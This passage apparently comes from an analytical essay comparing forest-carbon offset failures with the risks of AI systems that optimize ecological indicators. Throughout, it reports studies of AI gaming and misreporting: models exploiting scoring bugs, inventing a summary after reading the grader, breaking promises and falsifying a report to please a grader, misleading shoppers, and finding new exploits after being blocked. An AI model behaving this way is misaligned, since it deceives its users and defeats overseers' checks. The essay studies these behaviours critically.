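Each hectare switched from mixed forest to plantation adds 3 tonnes, so an objective that counts only carbon leads to 100 hectares of plantation and no mixed forest. The plan would be the same if the mixed forest took up 9.9 tonnes per hectare and each switch added only 0.1 tonnes, because the choice depends only on which type of forest takes up more carbon per hectare.

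Now suppose the owner also cares about wildlife, and values *m* hectares of mixed forest as much as 30√m tonnes of carbon a year. The first hectare is then worth 30 tonnes and the hundredth about 1.5.

| Carbon uptake of mixed forest (tonnes per hectare a year) | Mixed forest in the carbon-only plan | Mixed forest in the owner's best plan | Yearly loss from the carbon-only plan |
|---|---|---|---|
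| 7 | 0 ha | 25 ha | 75 t |
| 9 | 0 ha | 100 ha | 200 t |
| 9.9 | 0 ha | 100 ha | 290 t |

The owner loses most when the carbon gap is smallest. In the last row, the system gives up wildlife worth 300 tonnes of carbon to gain 10 tonnes.

Real forests don't satisfy all the assumptions in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A species count can't fall below zero, so the damage has a limit unless people place an enormous value on avoiding extinction. The experimental agents that managed simulated forests also fell far short of fully optimizing. More importantly, carbon and wildlife don't always compete. A system that maximized the carbon stored in 2100 might choose natural forest, while one that maximized carbon over the next decade would choose eucalyptus. But even the first system would have no reason to keep a shrub or a wetland if removing it would store more carbon.

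Some omissions from a reward are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. If its reward covers two of the rooms, a higher reward never means a worse result. If its reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. An omission is safe here as long as everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing included. A carbon target would probably fail this test because it leaves out all of water, wildlife, grazing and reflected sunlight.

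Language models already show a similar failure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, and another model graded each answer against a list of criteria. In the lists they analysed, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving out something undesirable.

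Even with a reliable grader, training raised the score but made the answers worse. Three leading AI models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when judging by the criteria, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when judging without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once and relied on AI judges. They also note that their evidence linking the decline to the unbalanced criteria is correlational.

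An AI optimizer is most likely to repeat this failure of the five, because it can happen even when measurement is perfect and no one is dishonest. A more capable system would make it worse, since it would find more ways to increase what the indicator counts at the expense of what it omits.

### Selecting favourable errors

REDD+ developers had only a few approved methods to compare. An AI system could compare millions of parcels and planting plans, so it would have far more chances to pick an overestimate, even without any intent to exaggerate.

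Suppose the real benefits of many possible sites follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each site's claimed benefit is its real benefit plus an independent, normally distributed measurement error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The estimates are right on average, but the errors account for nine tenths of the variance in the claims. The best guess for a site's real benefit is therefore:

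real benefit = 1 + (claimed benefit − 1) ÷ 10

| Sites chosen | Average claimed benefit | Average real benefit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Top 10% by claim | 6.55 | 1.55 | 5.0 |
| Top 1% by claim | 9.43 | 1.84 | 7.6 |
| Top 0.1% by claim | 11.65 | 2.06 | 9.6 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not fitted to offset data. As selection gets stricter, the gap between claimed and real benefit widens, but the real benefit still rises. A conservation fund that only wants good sites should therefore keep searching, as long as it doesn't believe the claims. Offsets are different because buyers use the claims to justify their own emissions. Moving from the top 10% to the top 1% adds about 0.3 units of real benefit per site, but also 2.6 units of emissions that are not offset.

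A buyer who knew how large the errors were could use the formula to correct the claims. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this kind of correction can be trusted only if its assumptions allow for how the world really works. In the REDD+ market, independent estimates of the errors came only after developers had sold many of the credits.

The rise in real benefit also depends on errors following a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tested other distributions by simulating the choice of the highest-scoring option from up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen option kept rising as the number of options grew. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are fairly common, searching more options could lose the benefit again. With the most extreme errors tested, the search produced almost no benefit, however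 many options it covered.

Nobody has established which kind of error is typical of forest data. Nine large issuers accounted for most of the excess in Swinfield and colleagues' sample. The size of those projects contributed, but the concentration is still a reason to worry that errors are heavy-tailed. If they are, a single badly mapped valley could do more damage to an optimizer's plan than thousands of small errors.

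More data wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fits the historical data well, the data come from a randomized trial, and separate data are available for checking. The recommended option still delivers none of the predicted gain, because the model is wrong about exactly the options the optimizer chooses. In forestry, carbon might rise with planting density in nearly every trial plot, leading an optimizer to recommend the highest density available, where the trees would die from crowding.

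*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect of selection in AI systems that try to improve themselves. A language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions, tested four new versions at a time on the same small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang then tested the final version on 600 questions that had not been used in the selection.

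The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In related runs where every rewrite was checked, most rewrites after the first made the model worse, so many apparent improvements were luck. Keeping the highest score was enough to cause this, even if the model did not cheat.

Hu and Tang could measure the error because their other questions had known answers. Forestry's nearest equivalent is a comparison with similar unprotected land, which takes years and has its own errors. An AI optimizer would almost certainly repeat this failure, although in many cases it would exaggerate the benefit of its choices while still making choices at least as good as those from a less thorough search.

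### Depending on weak checks

Unlike carbon project developers, an AI system doesn't hire its own auditor, but in reinforcement learning it depends on a grader, a program or person that scores its attempts. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour that benefits from any mistakes the grader makes.

**What reward hacking means.** AI researchers use the term reward hacking when a system scores well on its specified objective in ways its designers did not intend. Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing an imperfect measure leads to poor performance on the true goal. They call a measure hackable if there are two possible behaviours, A and B, for which:

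measure(A) > measure(B), but true goal(A) < true goal(B)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a measure hackable if a system can score better on it while doing worse on the true goal. The paper proves that when a system can choose from the full range of behaviours, including random mixtures of them, every measure is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same score. No carbon count ranks all possible plans for a landscape as its owners would, so every carbon count is hackable.

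This result is weaker than it sounds, because a hackable measure may never be hacked in practice. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports 30,400 small simulated tests of optimizing imperfect rewards. In 19.3% of them, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimization became stronger, so this failure was common but did not occur in most tests.

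*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, which counts a system as reward hacking only if it does worse on the true goal than some ordinary behavior would. By that standard, a REDD+ project that prevents a little deforestation and claims credit for ten times as much is not reward hacking, because the forest is better off than with no project. That standard seems too lenient for offsets, because the same project can leave the atmosphere worse off if the true goal also covers the emissions that buyers justify with the credits.

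**Why counterfactuals are hard to grade.** A grader can run code and see whether it produces the right answer. Tests can miss faults, but anyone can repeat them or add new ones, and a program that doesn't work will usually fail in use. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) contrasts tasks like this with open-ended ones such as medical advice, which have no correct answer to check against. It finds that models hack the lists of criteria that graders use instead.

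Avoided deforestation is even harder to grade, because its benefit depends on how much forest would have been lost without the project, which no one can observe even after waiting. A grader for an AI system would have to rely on an uncertain estimate, and training would reward the system for overestimates as well as for real protection.

Better graders help when they are available. Mahmoud and colleagues trained one version of their medical model with a cheap, error-prone grader and another with a stronger one. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that each version had just started to satisfy, according to its grader. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On a separate medical test, the version trained with the weak grader improved at first and then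 lost a quarter of its gain, even though its own grader's score kept rising.

A model might benefit from a grader's mistakes without knowing that the grader exists. A model that adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader will reward is more worrying, because it could treat every new check as another thing to satisfy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training.

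*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the results of an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish without it.

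| Version of the model | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader's preference in both cases, even though the leadership wanted the opposite. Its honesty in the last column is no more reassuring than its broken promises, because both seem to depend on what it predicted would score highly. The pattern appeared again in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report, a document worryingly similar to what a carbon project has to submit.

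Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack, measuring how much each model's coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The shift rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 afterwards in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. Reward-seeking is still distinct from reward hacking, because a model can learn a narrow trick without taking its grader into account, and a reward-seeking model may behave well if the grader is good.

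The evidence has important limits. The upward trend comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short programming tasks, and the researchers needed many attempts to find documents that reliably changed the models' beliefs. Nobody has run the same test on a system trained to manage land. Safety training might also reduce reward-seeking, although Højmark and colleagues warn that it might instead teach a model what its graders want to see.

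An ecological optimizer trained on a flawed carbon grader's decisions would probably learn to benefit from the flaws. It might also learn to aim for high grades even when that harms its owner's interests, but this is much less certain. A system that never trains on the grader's decisions has fewer opportunities to learn either behaviour, but it isn't completely safe. If an owner tries ten systems and keeps the one whose projects pass the most audits, the choice will favour systems that benefit from problems the auditors overlook.

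### Being paid before the outcome is known

Forest carbon projects often sold credits long before anyone could check the results. An AI system that learns by trial and error has the same problem in training. It may need thousands of attempts, and no developer can wait 50 years for the result of each one, so the reward has to come from a person's opinion of the plan or a simulator's prediction of its effects.

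In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a system learns from ratings given too early. They trained language models to advise simulated shoppers, who couldn't see all the product details. In the usual method, the shopper rates the advice at the end of the conversation. In the alternative, the shopper rates it after deciding what to buy and seeing a simulated outcome.

Liang and colleagues scored the real result separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. If the product was suitable, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. A shopper who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

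When the model was trained on ratings given before the outcome, satisfaction rose throughout training but the real result fell below zero, so the average shopper would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the model told a customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution that two of the options had it, when none did. When the ratings were given after the simulated outcome, satisfaction and real results rose together, and the model said that no option was suitable. A land manager who rates a restoration plan on the day it arrives is in a similar position to the shopper who rates early, but may have to wait until after retirement to see from the trees whether the advice was good.

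Liang and colleagues show that simulated outcomes can remove a system's incentive to mislead even when they are inaccurate, as long as the system's advice can't influence the prediction. If a separate model predicts the outcome without seeing the conversation, the system gains nothing by sounding optimistic. Verra's newer REDD+ method, under which developers no longer make the forecasts, is based on a similar idea.

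An independent prediction can still be wrong, and an optimizer can search for actions whose results it gets wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends Skalse and colleagues' impossibility result to systems that earn their reward in a learned simulator. In the original theory, almost any fixed list of possible behaviours has at least one useful measure that can't be hacked, but the new paper finds no such guarantee for simulators. An optimizer trained in a simulated forest might, for example, favour a mixture of species that the simulator wrongly predicts will survive drought.

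These results are compatible because they concern different ways of influencing a prediction. Keeping the simulator separate stops a system from using persuasion to get a high score, but the system can still choose plans that the simulator scores too highly. An ecological optimizer that learns by trial and error would therefore almost unavoidably repeat this failure in training. The amount of damage would depend on how much land people let it manage before the first real forests had grown.

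## How does an AI optimizer differ from a forestry programme?

The forestry failures are evidence about AI systems that optimize ecosystem indicators only by analogy. Such a system might avoid some of the mistakes people made but do more damage than people did in other cases, so the forestry record could lead us to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### Motive

REDD+ developers could sell more credits if they raised their baselines, and Philippine officials had a presidential target to meet. An AI system has no salary or career to protect. It acts on its instructions and on what its training rewarded, so an owner who wants honest estimates might expect to get them. If greed caused most of the over-crediting, the forestry record is too pessimistic a guide to how AI optimizers will behave.

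However, AI systems can cheat without any such motive. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code while showing they understood that users didn't want this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results of one METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was 95% when evaluators asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, and 70% when they said the work would help Alzheimer's research. The differences may be due to chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the cheating.

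*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes an experiment with a sales quota that closely resembles a planting quota. Language models had to record sales on the last day of a quarter, when there were too few valid sales to meet the quota. A model could still reach it by logging a colleague's sale, or one with too large a discount. This was one of eight settings with a loophole, and every leading model exploited most of them at least occasionally. In another setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize an article, but the file was empty. The model read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

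Training seems to contribute to AI systems' tendency to exploit loopholes. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited loopholes 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, possibly because much of the training involved code. A system trained mainly on land management might therefore become especially good at gaming land records, though the study did not test this.

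Using an AI with no personal greed also leaves its owner's motives in place, so it solves less of the problem than it might seem to. A carbon company that profits from a high baseline will still profit when software sets the baseline. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that an economy devoted to endless growth will train AI to pursue growth. *Expert Assessment* (2025) gives the example of oil companies using AI to find and extract oil faster, and traces the environmental risk to objectives that omit concerns such as deforestation.

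### Search, speed and available actions

People in forestry programmes found large errors in their indicators without looking very hard. An AI system would search far more thoroughly, so these errors would clearly be a bigger problem with AI than they were in forestry.

Fast decisions are a separate danger because trees grow slowly. Suppose a system approves 1,000 hectares of planting a day and the first survival counts arrive after a year. It will have committed 365,000 hectares, about twice the area of forest that the Philippines gained between 2010 and 2015, before anyone can notice a mistake. A ministry that needs months to sign contracts has more time to find out that its seedlings are dying.

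What an AI optimizer can do depends on what its owner allows. A system that only ranks parcels can do less than the Philippine environment department, which also changed the spacing between trees and certified its own sites, so the record of failed planting programmes is too pessimistic for such a system. A system that also buys land, hires crews and files the survival reports could interfere with both the forest and the measurements. Rogero describes coding agents that looked for other commands when developers blocked the ones they had used to cheat, so a list of forbidden actions may not be enough to prevent this.

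*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that even simple decision systems can alter the data they later learn from. If an optimizer buys cheap forest, for example, and farmers clear other land instead, next year's maps will show more deforestation outside its holdings. The system might then rate its purchases as more valuable than it had predicted.

### Knowledge of side effects

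Some forestry mistakes came from ignorance, such as planting Sri Lankan mangroves in water too deep for them. A language model with general ecological knowledge could catch mistakes like this before planting. Asking a model about one more side effect also costs little, whereas a forest department may have to hire a hydrologist. For both reasons, the forestry record is too pessimistic a guide to AI optimizers.

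A model's knowledge helps only if the model uses it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user never stated. For example, a request to delete old documents implicitly excludes files that have no backup. The best model met all the requirements in 48.3% of tasks. On tasks that risked irreversible harm, the best score was 50%. Models often failed because they acted before looking for relevant information that was available, the same mistake a forestry programme makes when it plants before a survey.

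Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and the models could not ask the user questions, so these scores don't measure how often models fail at ordinary work. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.1 scored only 20.5%, down from 44.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.

Making side effects explicit seems to help. In Northen and Wang's main test of ecological decisions, their original model chose irreversible harm in 77% of cases under maximum pressure. In a smaller set of scenarios that spelled out a benefit for people, nature and AI, the rate was 40%. The scenarios differed, so the explicit wording may not explain the whole drop. Northen and Wang also asked 21 commercial models to rate their concern for these goals. Only 11 gave a usable rating, and six of those ratings were much higher than the models' choices implied.

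### One error on many sites

When different people manage different forests, some of their mistakes cancel out. Suppose a company has 400 sites of equal size and its carbon estimate for each is typically wrong by 20 tonnes per hectare. If the errors are independent, the average across all sites will typically be wrong by 20 ÷ √400, or 1 tonne per hectare.

Now suppose one AI model makes all the estimates, and a quarter of the variance in its errors is common to every site. The total variance is 20², or 400, of which 100 is shared and 300 is not. The typical error in the average becomes:

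√(100 + 300 ÷ 400) ≈ 10 tonnes per hectare

The average is now ten times less accurate, and adding more sites would hardly help.

In forestry, one error can already affect many sites. A single regional average in California affected every project that used it as a baseline. With AI, an error can also spread from one system to another. Rogero recounts how OpenAI tried to give its models a "Nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favour mentions of goblins. The company then trained new models on some of the text this produced, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A mistaken preference for one tree species could spread in the same way and would be harder to notice.

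Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, warns that a local failure can spread when many organizations rely on the same models and data. The forestry record therefore understates this risk for AI, at least until someone finds the error. A developer can then correct every copy of a model at once, while the Philippine department would have to change the habits of field offices across the country.

### Inspecting, retraining and stopping the system

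An AI system can plan the same valley a thousand times, with one fact changed in each run. An inspector could, for example, tell the system in one run that an audit is coming and check whether the plan changes. Nobody can rerun the Philippine programme to see what its officers would have done without a quota.

Retraining can also change an AI system's behaviour quickly. Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment is not solved* that fairly simple additions to training nearly eliminated one type of harmful behaviour by AI agents in the company's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few forest departments have changed their behaviour that thoroughly within a year. But Leike also says researchers have made little progress on difficult tasks without clear right answers, and current methods depend on people being able to understand what a model is doing. A 50-year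 forest plan may have no clear right answer, and people may not be able to understand what the model is doing when it makes one.

Good results in one test can also hide a weakness. Northen and Wang's most heavily trained model had a low harm score of 0.086 in the normal test, but its score rose to 0.595 when they told it to sound green but follow the business figure. The most lightly trained model's score rose only from 0.004 to 0.068. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal the problem either. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

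Switching off software should be easier than closing a programme that employs thousands of people, although it would not bring back a forest the software had already cleared. Someone also has to notice the problem first. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months before a crash in July 2026 alerted the company. OpenAI removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found another way to use the same system. People could probably correct an AI system more easily than the forestry record suggests, but only if they inspect it regularly.

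### Did the forestry programmes try hard enough?

A programme run with little effort to meet its target provides little evidence about the effects of strong optimization. Underfunding, insecure land rights, corruption and neglect could each cause trees to die even if the indicator were excellent. These causes explain some failures much better than others.

| Case | Main rival explanation | Evidence about optimizing an indicator |
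|---|---|---|
| Philippine planting | Neglect after payments ended, made worse by insecure land rights | Strong for seedlings and hectares, weak for long-term survival |
| Himachal Pradesh | Poor choice of land | Weak, because nobody tested the effect of the targets |
| Chile's subsidy | Timber was already profitable | Strong that tree cover misleads, weak on the harm from the subsidy |
| REDD+ baselines | Honest forecasting errors | Fairly strong, because the errors mostly favoured developers |
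| California's upfront credits | Owners of carbon-rich forest had more reason to join | Strong, because this is itself selection on the indicator |

The direction of the errors helps to distinguish carelessness from optimization. Careless people should make mistakes in both directions, while people who select for a high score should mostly make mistakes that raise it. The negative areas in the Philippine database look like carelessness, but planting trees closer together to reach a quota looks like optimization. Nearly all of California's projects started above the regional average, which also looks like optimization because carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce it. Few REDD+ projects claimed less than they achieved, but this evidence is weaker because honest forecasters who all missed the same fall in deforestation could also have erred in one direction.

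The Philippine department tried hard to raise its indicator and succeeded on paper, but it neglected the forest the indicator stood for. Its failure is useful evidence about a target that leaves out tree survival, but it provides much less evidence about what would happen if a capable system spent the whole budget on keeping trees alive.

An AI project might repeat some forestry failures even if Goodhart's law had nothing to do with them, because the rival explanations could also apply to AI. A system whose owner won't pay for field surveys will plan from bad maps. Better software can't give villagers legal rights to their land, and a dishonest nursery can still deliver dying seedlings.

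### Which cases attract study?

Auditors, journalists and researchers are more likely to examine programmes that fail than ones that succeed. Suppose 20 of 100 programmes fail, and researchers study 60% of the failures but only 15% of the successes. They will study 12 of each, and a reader of their work would think that half of all programmes fail.

The campaigns in Sri Lanka and Turkey are well known partly because they went badly. The REDD+ evidence is less exposed to this selection bias because the largest synthesis covered nearly half of the early projects. The Himachal Pradesh evidence is also less exposed, because researchers chose that case expecting success. Results also differ so widely between projects that a handful of cases could make forestry programmes look better or worse than they are.

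The evidence about AI has similar biases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built loopholes into their settings, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded tasks that every model passed. Rogero wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. A collection of incidents also can't show how often systems behave well.

To get a fair sample, researchers would draw from a list of programmes compiled at launch, before anyone knew the results. They would include programmes with and without numerical targets, choose sites at random, and follow them all for the same period. To learn about AI, they would also need to compare similar land managed by an AI system, managed by people with the same budget, and left unmanaged. Pérez-Ortiz similarly proposes that developers compare their systems with simple rules and with using no AI.

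### Does AI need explicit ecological goals?

Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI can harm the environment even when it does exactly what its users intend. Self-driving technology, for example, reduces a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average. But people may travel more when driving is easier, and self-driving electric cars could emit about 8% more than ordinary electric ones over their lifetimes, including manufacturing. Only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines explicitly address the environment or non-human life. Pérez-Ortiz therefore wants designers to treat ecological limits as constraints from the start.

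Three other papers make related proposals. *Biospheric AI* (2024) calls for AI based on an ethics that values the whole biosphere. *Environmental alignment for artificial intelligence* (2025) defines the problem as keeping AI systems consistent with the health of the biosphere, but leaves open which goals those systems should have. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues want AI development to support "planetary stability".

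One objection is that ecological damage eventually harms people, so AI that properly served human interests would prevent it. Pérez-Ortiz replies convincingly that waiting for signs of human harm can delay action until the damage is hard to reverse. A species that people never use might also not count at all under the human-centred view.

A stronger objection is that forestry programmes already had explicit ecological goals. They pursued stored carbon and forest area, which are ecological indicators, and still damaged grasslands and rivers. Adding biodiversity to the objective would help only to the extent that the biodiversity index was good. Pérez-Ortiz accepts that metrics will "always be reductionist" and prefers AI that helps people explore possible futures to AI that makes decisions automatically. That would avoid some of the danger, but the danger would return if an official always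 picked the future with the highest score.

Pérez-Ortiz also predicts that in complex problems where people disagree about goals, AI systems built for narrow objectives are more likely to increase instability than reduce it. The forestry record fits this prediction but does not test it, because no AI system was involved. Researchers could test it on AI systems, but they would need a measure of instability, which could have the same weaknesses as any other indicator.

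### Will every optimized indicator fail?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that there is always a gap between the objective and the real goal, because training never makes a model follow its objective perfectly and nobody can write an objective that captures everything people want. As with errors in forest data, the danger grows as extreme gaps become more common. In what researchers call the benign case, the real goal has more extreme values than the gap, and optimization stays useful. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can tell in advance where the harm will begin, because that would require a mathematical description of the real goal. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization.

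The best reply comes from the same theory, in which the benign case is possible and the proofs cover only particular families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default", but they do not show that every indicator fails. In the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, strong optimization eventually reduced the true reward in only about a fifth of tests. A forest can also hold only so much carbon, so mathematical results about unlimited losses may not apply to it.

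Not knowing the breaking point in advance would matter less if people could tell when they had passed it. But damage to a forest appears slowly, so this part of the argument is stronger for ecological optimizers than for many other AI systems.

### Can capable models work out what people want?

Optimists expect a capable model to understand that a request for more carbon isn't permission to dry up a river. *Alignment will happen by default* argues that models have become better at following developers' intentions even as developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning. It cites an experiment in which a model made illegal trades under pressure from its managers. Clear instructions not to trade illegally reduced the rate to nearly 0%, and instructions encouraging it raised the rate to nearly 100%. On this view, the model was mostly trying to work out what its managers wanted. Northen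 and Wang's results fit this explanation, since the largest increase in harm came when they told the model to ignore side effects.

Some less optimistic researchers accept part of this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

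The main reply is that a system can understand an intention without acting on it, as METR's results show. A commenter on *Alignment will happen by default* cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks even when asked to report the problem instead. Greater capability doesn't reliably solve this. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a study in which more capable models generally cheated more on impossible tasks, although Rogero found mixed results across several studies.

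The people affected may also have no single intention to infer. A carbon buyer may want dense forest where a herder wants grass and a village downstream wants water. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that leading models systematically failed to recognize when people's stated preferences did not settle what to do. A model with this weakness could present a planting plan as the community's choice when the community had never agreed on one.

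## Which remedies have worked, and would they work for AI?

Carbon programmes have changed some of the rules that allowed over-crediting, and most of these changes have a counterpart in the design of an AI system. Researchers have checked several of the rule changes against data from real forests. They have tested the AI counterparts mainly in simulations and written scenarios, and have not tested some of them at all.

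### Taking the baseline away from the developer

Under VM0048, Verra's newer REDD+ method, independent data providers set the baselines from risk maps, so developers no longer make the forecasts. The providers start from each jurisdiction's record of past deforestation, according to Verra's *Activity Data Availability*.

Calyx Global compared 15 established Brazilian projects with the new maps and expected the projects to issue about 40% fewer credits on average. Some could lose 90% or more. Pankhurst's master's thesis, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, also found that jurisdictional baselines gave more conservative estimates.

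A 40% cut may still be too small. If a project claimed 4.1 times its real benefit, the average in Swinfield and colleagues' sample, removing 40% of its credits would leave it claiming about 2.5 times that benefit. This is only a rough guide, because the 15 Brazilian projects may have started with lower ratios.

Developers still choose the figures for carbon per hectare and monitor their own forest loss. For now, they can also avoid the new maps by requesting verification early. In April 2026, nine projects in Peru and three Brazilian states were seeking verification, and Calyx Global expected only three of the projects to use the maps.

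The data providers have no direct financial stake in the number of credits, which Swinfield and colleagues consider a substantial improvement. But the industry is small. Verra has assigned the Philippines and the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso to Space Intelligence. Edward Mitchard, a leading critic of the 2023 over-crediting study, works there. His role is a good reason to publish the company's maps and let others check them, though it doesn't make the maps wrong.

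For an AI optimizer, the equivalent is to have an outside party set the baseline for judging its results. The owner should also finalize the list of parcels before the system sees that baseline, so that the system can't choose parcels where the baseline is too high.

### When a whole country sells credits

ART TREES, a standard run by the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions, issues credits to whole countries and provinces. Its baseline is the jurisdiction's average emissions over the previous five years. ICVCM's *Board Observations REDD Removals* (2026) defends historical averages on the grounds that a government, unlike a project developer, can in principle control the causes of forest change.

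However, past deforestation is a poor guide to the next few years. *Optimal durations of reference and crediting periods for estimating emission reductions* (Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff, 2026) used satellite records for 71 tropical countries and territories from 1990 to 2025 to compare average deforestation in each possible reference period with deforestation in the period that followed. The two differed by an average of 69% of the reference level when the reference period was five years, and by 56% when it was ten.

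Some of those changes came from real conservation policies, so the 69% is not all forecasting error. But a country whose deforestation fell by 30% might have done nothing to cause it. Gamarra and colleagues reduced the discrepancy to 11% by choosing the best period lengths for each country, but they chose them after seeing the whole record. A country allowed to make the same choice could pick whichever period gave it the most credits.

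Errors in both directions don't cancel out, because no jurisdiction receives negative credits. Suppose ten provinces each lose 1,000 hectares a year and none changes its policies. In the next period, the yearly loss falls by 300 hectares in five provinces and rises by 300 in the other five. Total deforestation doesn't change, but the first five can claim 1,500 hectares of avoided loss a year. Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, expect this effect to cause significant over-crediting.

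The problem gets worse if provinces are more likely to enrol when they expect deforestation to fall. The draft that Schneider and colleagues reviewed let a jurisdiction backdate its start by up to four years, so it could see part of the result before deciding to join. Swinfield and colleagues warn that the prospect of enrolment could prompt landowners to clear forest early, which would raise the baseline. They say random enrolment would avoid systematic bias, but this is true only if the scheme subtracts increases in deforestation as well as crediting decreases.

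Countries with a lot of forest and little deforestation have almost no room to reduce losses below past levels, so TREES lets them add up to 0.05% of their carbon stock to the baseline. According to Carbon Pulse, 84% of Guyana's 33.5 million credits for 2016–2020 came from this adjustment. The adjustment is based on the assumption that the threat to these forests is growing, but Schneider and colleagues cite research in which deforestation had fallen in 132 of 310 such jurisdictions.

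In May 2026, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM) decided to withhold its quality label from these credits until ART changes its rules. ICVCM's *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026) requires jurisdictions to summarize their "new or ongoing" actions and explain how those actions address the causes of deforestation. An ongoing action might have continued without the credits, so this is a fairly weak test. EDF's *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility of ART TREES HFLD* (2026) defends the credits, 58.4 million of which ART had already issued, because they help fund Indigenous peoples and local communities who keep forests standing. That is a good reason to pay for these forests, but it doesn't justify letting an airline use the payment to offset its emissions.

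An AI developer who reports only the sites where a system did well creates the same bias as a scheme without negative credits. A fair score would include every site where the system started work, count losses as well as gains, and use a start date chosen in advance.

### Comparing projects with similar land afterwards

Ex post crediting replaces the forecast with what happened on similar unprotected land. The Permanent Additional Carbon Tonne (PACT) method, developed at Cambridge, uses matching to find that land.

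In *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on 27 placebo projects. They treated each project as if it had begun in 2011 and compared four methods over the next ten years. Since nobody had intervened at these sites, a good method should predict the deforestation that actually occurred there.

| Method | Average error (percentage points a year) | Fit (1 is perfect) |
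|---|---|---|
| Matched plots, measured afterwards | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Forecast from plots matched in an earlier decade | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Forecast from the surrounding region | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Forecast from the project's own past | 0.90 | 0.13 |

Matching afterwards was clearly the most precise method, but it overestimated deforestation by an average of 0.30 percentage points a year. That is more than the median benefit of 0.18 points in the 17 projects whose over-crediting Swinfield and colleagues analysed. The placebo sites may have faced different threats from those projects, so the projects might not share this bias. The three forecasts underestimated deforestation, perhaps because clearing sped up after 2011, and would have led to too few credits on average. The test therefore supports matching as the more accurate method, but doesn't show that it is conservative.

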